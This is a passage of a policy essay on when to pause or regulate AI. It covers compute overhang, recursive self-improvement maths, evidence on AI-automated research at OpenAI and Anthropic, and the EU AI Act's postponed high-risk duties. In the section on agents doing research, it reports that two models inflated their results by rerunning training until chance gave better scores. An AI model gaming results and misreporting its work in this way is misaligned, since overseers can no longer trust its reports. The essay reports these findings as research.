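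| What stops for two years | Effective compute afterwards, compared with the start | Lasting setback |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 144 times | None |
| Training runs and the supply of new chips | 9 times | 13 months |
| Training runs and research into methods | 16 times | 11 months |
| All three | Unchanged | 24 months |

Stopping only the training runs gains two years during the pause and nothing afterwards, because AI would then jump back to its old path. Influenza similarly returned in 1918 to American cities that reopened while most people were still susceptible. The jump could also be more dangerous than steady progress, because nobody would have learned from the systems in between.

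The first row is a worst case. Developers need time to plan and carry out a much larger training run, and companies with no new models to sell would probably buy fewer chips. Research into methods would also slow, since some improvements show their full value only in large runs. A regulator could prevent the jump by raising the compute limit in steps, though that would make the pause longer.

Preventing an overhang entirely would also mean stopping chip production and research. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, so their proposed ban covers infrastructure and algorithms. Sanders's draft U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt construction of new data centres, but chips could still go into existing ones or abroad. Research is the hardest to stop, because a new idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

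Better methods would also weaken the 10^25 FLOP limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, as they would any fixed compute threshold. In the extreme case Bostrom describes, the pause lasts until people can run a dangerous system on consumer hardware, and then nobody can control it.

### Earlier or later?

On Bostrom's assumptions, a later pause is worth much more than an earlier one, provided it comes before launch. Before AGI exists, safety research reduces the risk by 5–10% a year, so six extra months would remove about 3–5% of the risk. Six months starting when AGI first exists would remove about 34%, roughly 7 to 14 times as much. The time gained by an early pause can also be lost to an overhang, in which development speeds up after the pause, while tests and repairs on a finished system remain useful.

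The value of a pause therefore rises with delay at first, then drops suddenly. It rises as the systems available for study come to resemble the dangerous one, and falls to zero when someone launches that system without adequate safeguards. Bostrom concedes that there may be a series of releases rather than a single launch, which makes it hard to tell in advance when the drop will come. AI systems that do AI research could also leave less time to act between the first warning and the launch.

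The main argument for an earlier pause is that a later one might not happen at all. More companies can train frontier models each year, which makes an agreement harder to reach and to verify. If a six-month pause today had a 50% chance of holding and a later one had a 5% chance, the advantage of waiting would mostly disappear. It would also disappear if the burst of safety progress never came, because a six-month pause would then reduce the risk by about the same proportion whenever it happened.

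A government that wants the option of a late pause needs to have inspectors, tests and the legal power to stop a training run in place beforehand. Phases 2a and 2b last 16 months in Bostrom's example, and a legislature could easily spend that long on a bill while developers were free to launch. The need to prepare early is the best argument for the Sanders and Casar bill, which would use its pause to build a regulator, but Congress could also create the regulator without a pause.

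## AI systems that do AI research

Of the things AI policy tries to slow down, AI research done by AI is the most like an infection, because a better model can speed up the research that produces the next one. If each model speeds up research by more than the last one did, progress compounds, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Acting late against this process could do far more harm than imposing an export control late. How much more depends on how strong the feedback is and whether it has begun.

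### When research feeds on itself

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress. In the AI version, A is the level of the software (how much a given amount of computing power can achieve) and E is research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-b}E^{a}$$

The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. The exponent b measures how much harder it gets to find improvements as researchers use up the easy ones.

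If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is A^(a−b). When a/b is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. When a/b is exactly 1, the rate is constant and the software improves exponentially. When a/b is below 1, the rate falls, because good ideas get scarcer faster than AI adds research effort.

In the table, a is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If b is 0.75, the ratio is 1.33 and each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before. If b is 1.25, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling takes 19% longer.

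| Doublings so far | Time taken (ratio 1.33) | Next doubling | Time taken (ratio 0.8) | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 years | 6 months | 5.3 years | 2 years |
| 8 | 4.7 years | 3 months | 15.9 years | 4 years |
| 12 | 5.5 years | 6 weeks | 37 years | 8 years |
| 16 | 5.9 years | 3 weeks | 79 years | 16 years |

With the higher ratio, all later doublings fit into 6.3 years, however many there are. Software can't improve forever, so something would have to stop the process before those years are up. With the lower ratio, the doublings keep getting further apart. The two paths look similar at first, since the second doubling takes 10 months with the higher ratio and 14 with the lower.

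### Is the ratio above 1?

The best-known estimates come from Forethought, a research group. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used past data on how much research effort it took to improve AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. That range includes both paths in the table, and because the middle value is so close to 1, a modest drag could turn acceleration into slowdown.

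Limited computing power is the most likely drag. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI can add to the number of researchers much faster than factories can add to the number of chips. Suppose research effort combines labour L with compute for experiments K:

$$E = L^{s}K^{1-s}$$

If AI multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed, the ratio falls from a/b to s × a/b. If a/b is 1.2 and s is 0.6, the ratio falls to 0.72 and growth slows. With the same a/b, growth would speed up only if s were above 0.83. If labour and compute can't substitute for each other at all, extra AI researchers wouldn't speed up research, because the fixed supply of chips would limit it.

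Eth and Davidson considered both this objection and the months it takes to train a model from scratch, and thought there were ways around them. For example, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the software improves, the ratio returns to 1.2. This helps less if researchers can test their best ideas only in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the biggest improvements of recent years save more compute in large runs than in small ones, which supports the sceptics.

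AI could also help design better chips and produce more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, treat these as separate feedback loops. Both loops would ease the shortage of compute, though building a factory takes much longer than changing an algorithm.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, calls compute a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more compute, so the increase doesn't show what AI would do with a fixed supply. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), outside evaluators who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic saw no obvious bottleneck that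 would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so readers can't check it.

### What agents can do without help

In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the research tasks its staff give them without human help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so the rise may be partly due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

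Agents' success also varies widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did in the summer.

Two other tests gave agents a whole research project. In one, an Epoch AI experiment described in Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, but the model seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5 achieved almost none of the gain (2% in Owen's full report).

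Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human method in their training data but still couldn't match it. Agents therefore have trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

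In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers with two unpublished papers to share their research questions with an agent. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for GPUs. It did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who supplied the questions then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

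The agent's first ideas were similar to the human authors'. But it tested them on small, improvised datasets, and on each question it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agent added caveats instead of changing its approach. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

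The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with, but the failures were clear. Both tests used models that developers have since replaced, and the gap between AI and human ideas may be closing. OpenAI's staff sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people, but said that the company's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

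### Why task success doesn't measure research speed

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a task that would take the researcher three hours, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At a 23% success rate, the task takes the researcher 2.8 hours on average, and at 46% it takes 2.1 hours. Doubling the success rate therefore makes the researcher about a third faster. Checking takes longer when agents exaggerate their results, and if it takes an hour and a half, delegating saves no time even at a 46% success rate.

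Agents speed up only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.5 times faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Researchers can also respond by doing different work, which makes output even harder to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, analyzed an eightfold rise in code output among Anthropic's researchers, which either of two explanations could account for. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster, with researchers spending the time they saved on the next bottleneck. Or AI may have sped up coding much less, but extra code was valuable enough for researchers to write a lot more of it.

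A better test measures how long people take to reach a given result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, but it tests the growth equation's assumption that a better model makes research faster.

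### Has research sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure the speed of AI R&D across a whole company. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied private data on models, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

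Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

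The estimate applies to well-defined tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe don't contradict the estimate, because people at Anthropic can choose the problems and abandon bad approaches while agents do the engineering.

AI creates a feedback loop in research only if the speed-up it provides keeps growing as the models improve. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast and the next model added nothing further, progress would continue at the new speed without accelerating.

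Readers of METR's report disagreed about whether it will. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability inside AI companies. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times what OpenAI reported and 41 times what Google reported. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied.

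Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, but agents doing short tasks can still speed up research when a person directs many of them at once. There is fairly strong evidence that AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, but the evidence that this speed-up is leading to further speed-ups is still weak.

### Signs that the loop has closed

The clearest sign would be a speed-up that grows with each generation of models while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay about the same. Both have changed so far, so an evaluator would have to separate out their effects, as METR tried to do. Another sign would be an agent that passed a test like Epoch AI's or produced a paper that the original authors would accept.

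Companies could also report how much people still contribute. OpenAI found that, over six months, more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. If that share fell close to zero and agents began to decide which projects to pursue, people would no longer set the pace. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its compute. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

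Companies have set their own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to FutureSearch, Google lists Gemini 4 Argon as having reached neither of the company's two thresholds for automated research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities are also getting harder to measure as models improve. A government that waits for an unmistakable sign may therefore get it late.

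### Which measures lose their value fastest

Reporting rules lose value slowly at first. New York's law normally allows three months between reports on internal AI use. In the accelerating example, three months is a quarter of the doubling time at the start and the whole doubling time after 4.7 years, so a schedule that works now would later leave officials a full doubling behind.

Outsiders also need to check the reports. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The gap is small, but a government would want to know about it.

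A limit on automated research could lose its value much faster. Suppose that a limit freezes research effort at the level it has reached, and that software becomes dangerous after ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement. The table uses the accelerating example.

| Limit begins after | Time left without the limit | Time left with the limit | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 years | 2 years | 23 years | 21 years |
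| 4.1 years | 13 months | 5.2 years | 4 years |
| 4.7 years | 5.5 months | 11.5 months | 6 months |

Delaying the limit by 19 months, from the first row to the last, cuts the gain from 21 years to six months. When the latest limit begins, AI already does 256 times as much research as at the start, and the limit allows all of that research to continue. If the ratio were 0.8 instead, a limit that began after the same eight doublings would still gain about 11 years, and the government would have almost 16 years to introduce it. These figures assume that the limit works perfectly and nothing else changes, so the steep fall matters more than the exact numbers.

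Limits on using AI systems for AI research would be only partly effective in practice. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI examined, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but their increased use of other models offset about 85% of the fall. A limit on one model would do little to slow a company's research as a whole. Limiting the total computing power that AI agents may use for research would work better, if inspectors could tell research from other work.

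The leading companies have begun to discuss limits they would adopt themselves. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He later suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief scientist replied with Anthropic's data, but thought that loss had drawbacks as a basis for limits (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build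 a model that was much better at research.

A ban on recursive self-improvement, such as the narrower bill that Representative Casar has suggested, would keep most of its value until AI systems could improve themselves without human help, and would then lose it quickly. Before that point, the law would stop companies from developing something they don't yet have. Afterwards, they would have models able to continue the research, and officials would have to find every copy. But a ban that takes effect now would also have to define how much AI assistance is too much, when Claude already leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. Legislators could require that humans control which projects go ahead, as they mostly still do.

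### AI for safety research

AI can also speed up research on making AI safe. If safer models can take on more of this research, each advance might speed up the next here too, which could offset some of the danger from faster development.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). AI agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But each failure had a score that the agents could try to improve, and nobody yet has a reliable score for whether a highly capable model is hiding its aims.

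Agents are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test called *TASTE*, in which a model chooses the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people score an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

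This could leave safety research behind even if AI speeds it up. Suppose a new generation of models appears every 12 months, and making each one safe also takes 12 months. If AI makes development twice as fast but safety work only 1.3 times as fast, the next generation arrives after six months but takes about nine to make safe, so the shortfall grows by about three months with every generation. More agents and chips for safety research would help with problems where progress can be scored. For other problems, developers would have to slow down, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring.

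## Business adoption and the European Union's AI Act

AI has spread much more slowly through ordinary businesses than through the companies that build it. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, while about three-quarters of American businesses did not use AI that autumn. The pace of adoption affects how long lawmakers can wait to regulate the use of AI, for example by requiring companies to test hiring tools for bias before selling them. If most of the use is still to come, lawmakers can act late and still prevent most of the harm. But if businesses quickly come to depend on AI, a late rule may be too costly to apply.

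### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Larger firms are more likely to use it. An earlier Census Bureau study, summarised in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Two-thirds of the firms using AI did so mainly to help with existing tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

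Many people use AI, but most of them don't use it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily. The share is higher when home use is included. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* estimates that 62% of Americans used generative AI at work or at home in May 2026, and about a quarter of those users used it every day. Only 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

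### Why early growth misleads

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. If y is the share of businesses that have adopted a technology, the simplest version is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\,(1-y)$$

The growth rate depends on both the share of businesses that have adopted, because others copy them, and the share that have not. The same equation describes a simple epidemic in which nobody recovers. At first the share yet to adopt, 1 − y, is close to 1, so adoption grows exponentially. Growth slows later because few businesses are left to adopt. The table assumes that 1% of businesses have adopted at the start and that this share initially doubles in about a year.

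| Year | If growth stayed exponential | S-curve | Added in the past year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 2 |
| 4 | 16% | 14% | 6 |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 11 |
| 6 | 64% | 39% | 15 |
| 7 | Over 100% | 56% | 17 |
| 8 | – | 72% | 16 |
| 10 | – | 91% | 7 |

Once about a quarter of businesses have adopted, growth is nearly linear for several years. The curve can also level off well below 100%, and it is hard to predict from early figures where it will stop.

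American businesses seem to be on a slower curve than this one. If the Census Bureau's two figures are comparable, adoption rose from 18% to 25% in about a year, a pace that would take it to about 43% at the end of 2028 and 50% in mid-2029. In 2025 Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted an S-curve to payments data from Ramp, a corporate card company, and projected about 80% adoption by 2028, but Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers may adopt new technology earlier than most. Executives in seven countries expect little further spread. They expect only a net 4% of their firms to start using AI in the next three years, though many already use it.

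### The case that there is time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known argument that AI adoption will be slow. It distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and fitting the product into people's habits, organisations and laws. A better model speeds up the first stage but leaves most of the later obstacles in place.

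Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors added little to measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor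 who has not yet recognized the condition.

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman note that some experts want to slow AI adoption deliberately, partly to allow more time to find dangers and write rules. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of that slowing happens anyway. But they count the AI Act as one reason adoption is slow in high-stakes work, so a government that postpones its rules because adoption is slow removes one of the things slowing it.

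### The evidence for faster adoption

Individuals took up chatbots quickly. Epoch AI would have expected ChatGPT to take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30%, based on the history of household technologies. It estimates that ChatGPT reached those levels of weekly use in just under two years and about two and a half years, respectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

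Some writers say that adoption itself is speeding up exponentially. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), notes that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in a later guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that social networks are of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas a chatbot is useful from the first day. ChatGPT also took about another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. People may also have access to a capability without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

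AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious institutions, set the pace of AI adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys evidently used different questions and different groups of doctors, so neither shows conclusively how fast medicine is changing.

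Informal use of AI is a problem for the AI Act no matter how common it is. The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, so it applies more easily to a company that sells software for ranking job applicants than to a manager who pastes applicants' CVs into a general chatbot.

The AI Futures Project is also less interested in most businesses than in AI companies, governments and armed forces. Slow adoption by shops and factories is no reason to expect these groups to adopt AI slowly, and the Act does not cover military uses. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. For ordinary businesses, though, the 2026 figures fit their account well. Many people have tried AI, but far fewer companies have reorganised enough for it to affect their profits.

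### Postponing the high-risk duties

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and law enforcement and some in medical devices. A provider (the company that develops or sells the system) must manage the system's risks, meet standards for its data, and assess whether the system complies with the Act before putting it on the market.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) set most of its duties to apply from August 2026 and the last of them from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties until some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, or until a final deadline if that came first. Parliament and the member states kept the final deadlines but dropped the readiness condition, which gave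 companies what the Council of the EU's *Timeline* calls a "fixed timeline".

| | Stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools | Systems built into regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Postponement | 16 months | 12 months |

Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which was added after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. European lawmakers could therefore add a rule quickly after a new harm appeared, even while delaying others.

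The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing the standards companies would use to comply and in establishing the national authorities that would enforce the duties.

### What each month costs

Delay reduces the value of the duties mainly because people are harmed before they take effect. A faulty hiring tool that wrongly rejects people in 2027 harms those people, but it does not produce more faulty tools. Each month of delay therefore loses about a month of the protection the duties would have given, so their value falls almost linearly.

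The losses grow somewhat as more businesses adopt AI. If the use of high-risk systems in Europe grows as fast as business use of AI has grown in the United States, it will rise by almost half in 16 months, so the losses in the last month of the delay will be almost 50% larger than in the first. This growth is slow compared with that of an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days, which grows by the same proportion in two days.

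The postponement will leave some systems uncovered even after December 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, until the provider significantly changes their design. The 2026 regulation clarifies that a company that has sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties. Suppose companies launch ten high-risk products a month and leave each one unchanged for three years. Each month of postponement then exempts ten more products for 36 months each, or 360 product-months, and the full 16-month postponement exempts 5,760.

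In this example, the sixteenth month of delay reduces the measure's value by as much as the first. In practice the loss may be larger, because companies have a reason to launch products shortly before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. But software usually changes much more often than once every three years, so many exemptions could be short.

The loss is probably smaller than 16 months of full protection, because without standards or working authorities the duties might have achieved little in their first year. If the standards are ready by December 2027, the postponement will also have led to better rules. If they are late again, companies will be able to make the same argument for another postponement.

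### Kim's simulation

Kim's model of the AI Act makes delay look much more damaging. In the model, starting the law a year earlier cuts the "social burden" by about twice as much as taking a year off the rollout. But the two-to-one ratio comes from how the model defines the midpoint of the law's coverage:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = L + \frac{D}{2}$$

Here L is the time until the rollout starts and D is the length of the rollout, so shortening L by a year matters twice as much as shortening D by a year. This ratio isn't based on any evidence about AI or the law.

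The high-risk duties start on a single date for each class of system, L + D, rather than phasing in along a curve like this, so a year saved at either stage brings that date forward by a year. The postponement lengthens the rollout for stand-alone systems from 24 months to 40, which raises the burden in Kim's model by about 45%. If the European Union had instead passed the whole Act 16 months later and kept the two-year rollout, the burden in the model would have risen by about 88%, even though the duties for hiring tools would have started on the same day.

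The size of the burden also depends on Kim's assumption that AI spreads through society as fast as training compute grows. Kim converts the six-month doubling time of training compute into a growth rate of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.39 a year. But a developer can double its training compute without any more businesses adopting AI. Kim includes a coefficient for how much of the growth in capability turns into social impact, but sets it to 1 to simulate the greatest possible pressure.

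As a result, the model puts AI 20% of the way through its spread on the day ChatGPT launched and 98% of the way by the end of November 2026, when about a quarter of American businesses used it. Replacing only Kim's technology curve with one that fits the two Census Bureau figures cuts the burden from 1.51 to about 0.1. The law then overtakes adoption in August 2024, within weeks of entering into force. This result is no more believable than the original, because none of the high-risk duties applied in 2024, but it shows that the alarming figures come from treating growth in compute as growth in adoption.

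### What makes late rules harder

Businesses' dependence on AI is a better reason to worry about delay. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

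How long removal takes depends on what a company has built. A company that rents a model over the internet can sometimes replace it in days. Epoch AI found that on one marketplace for AI models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the latest version within two months of its release. This is the easiest kind of switch because the developer stays the same. A company that has trained an open-weight model on its own data and built products around it would have to repeat much of that work with another model. "Years" is believable for such a company, though the chairs have a reason to stress the difficulty because they are arguing for restrictions.

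In this case delay raises the cost of the rule, even if the harm per month stays the same. The cost can rise faster than adoption, because more companies use the models and each company builds more on top of them. The reorganisation that slows adoption also makes it hard to undo. A factory owner who had rebuilt around electric motors, for example, was not going to return to steam. A rule that covers only new purchases avoids most of the cost of removing models, but leaves the existing ones in use.

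AI companies start lobbying before other businesses depend on AI. Emborg describes how, in 2023, barely a year after ChatGPT's release, AI companies lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the Act. As adoption spreads, companies that use AI gain a reason to join the lobbying.

A late rule can still work if it leaves the technology in place. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Automated high-frequency trading, by then a large part of the market, is thought to have contributed. Regulators let traders keep their systems and, about five weeks later, approved new circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these curbs as an example of how governments can regulate dangerous uses as they arise. Circuit breakers have not prevented every disorderly day since,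 but they contain a known kind of failure.

Regulators had an advantage in 2010 because share trades pass through a small number of exchanges, which could apply the trading pause to everyone at once. Hiring tools run inside thousands of companies, and rejected applicants rarely learn that software played a part. The AI Act deals with this by putting most of its high-risk duties on the companies that provide the tools, which are far fewer than the companies that use them. A late rule can work fairly quickly through those providers, except on the products it exempts.
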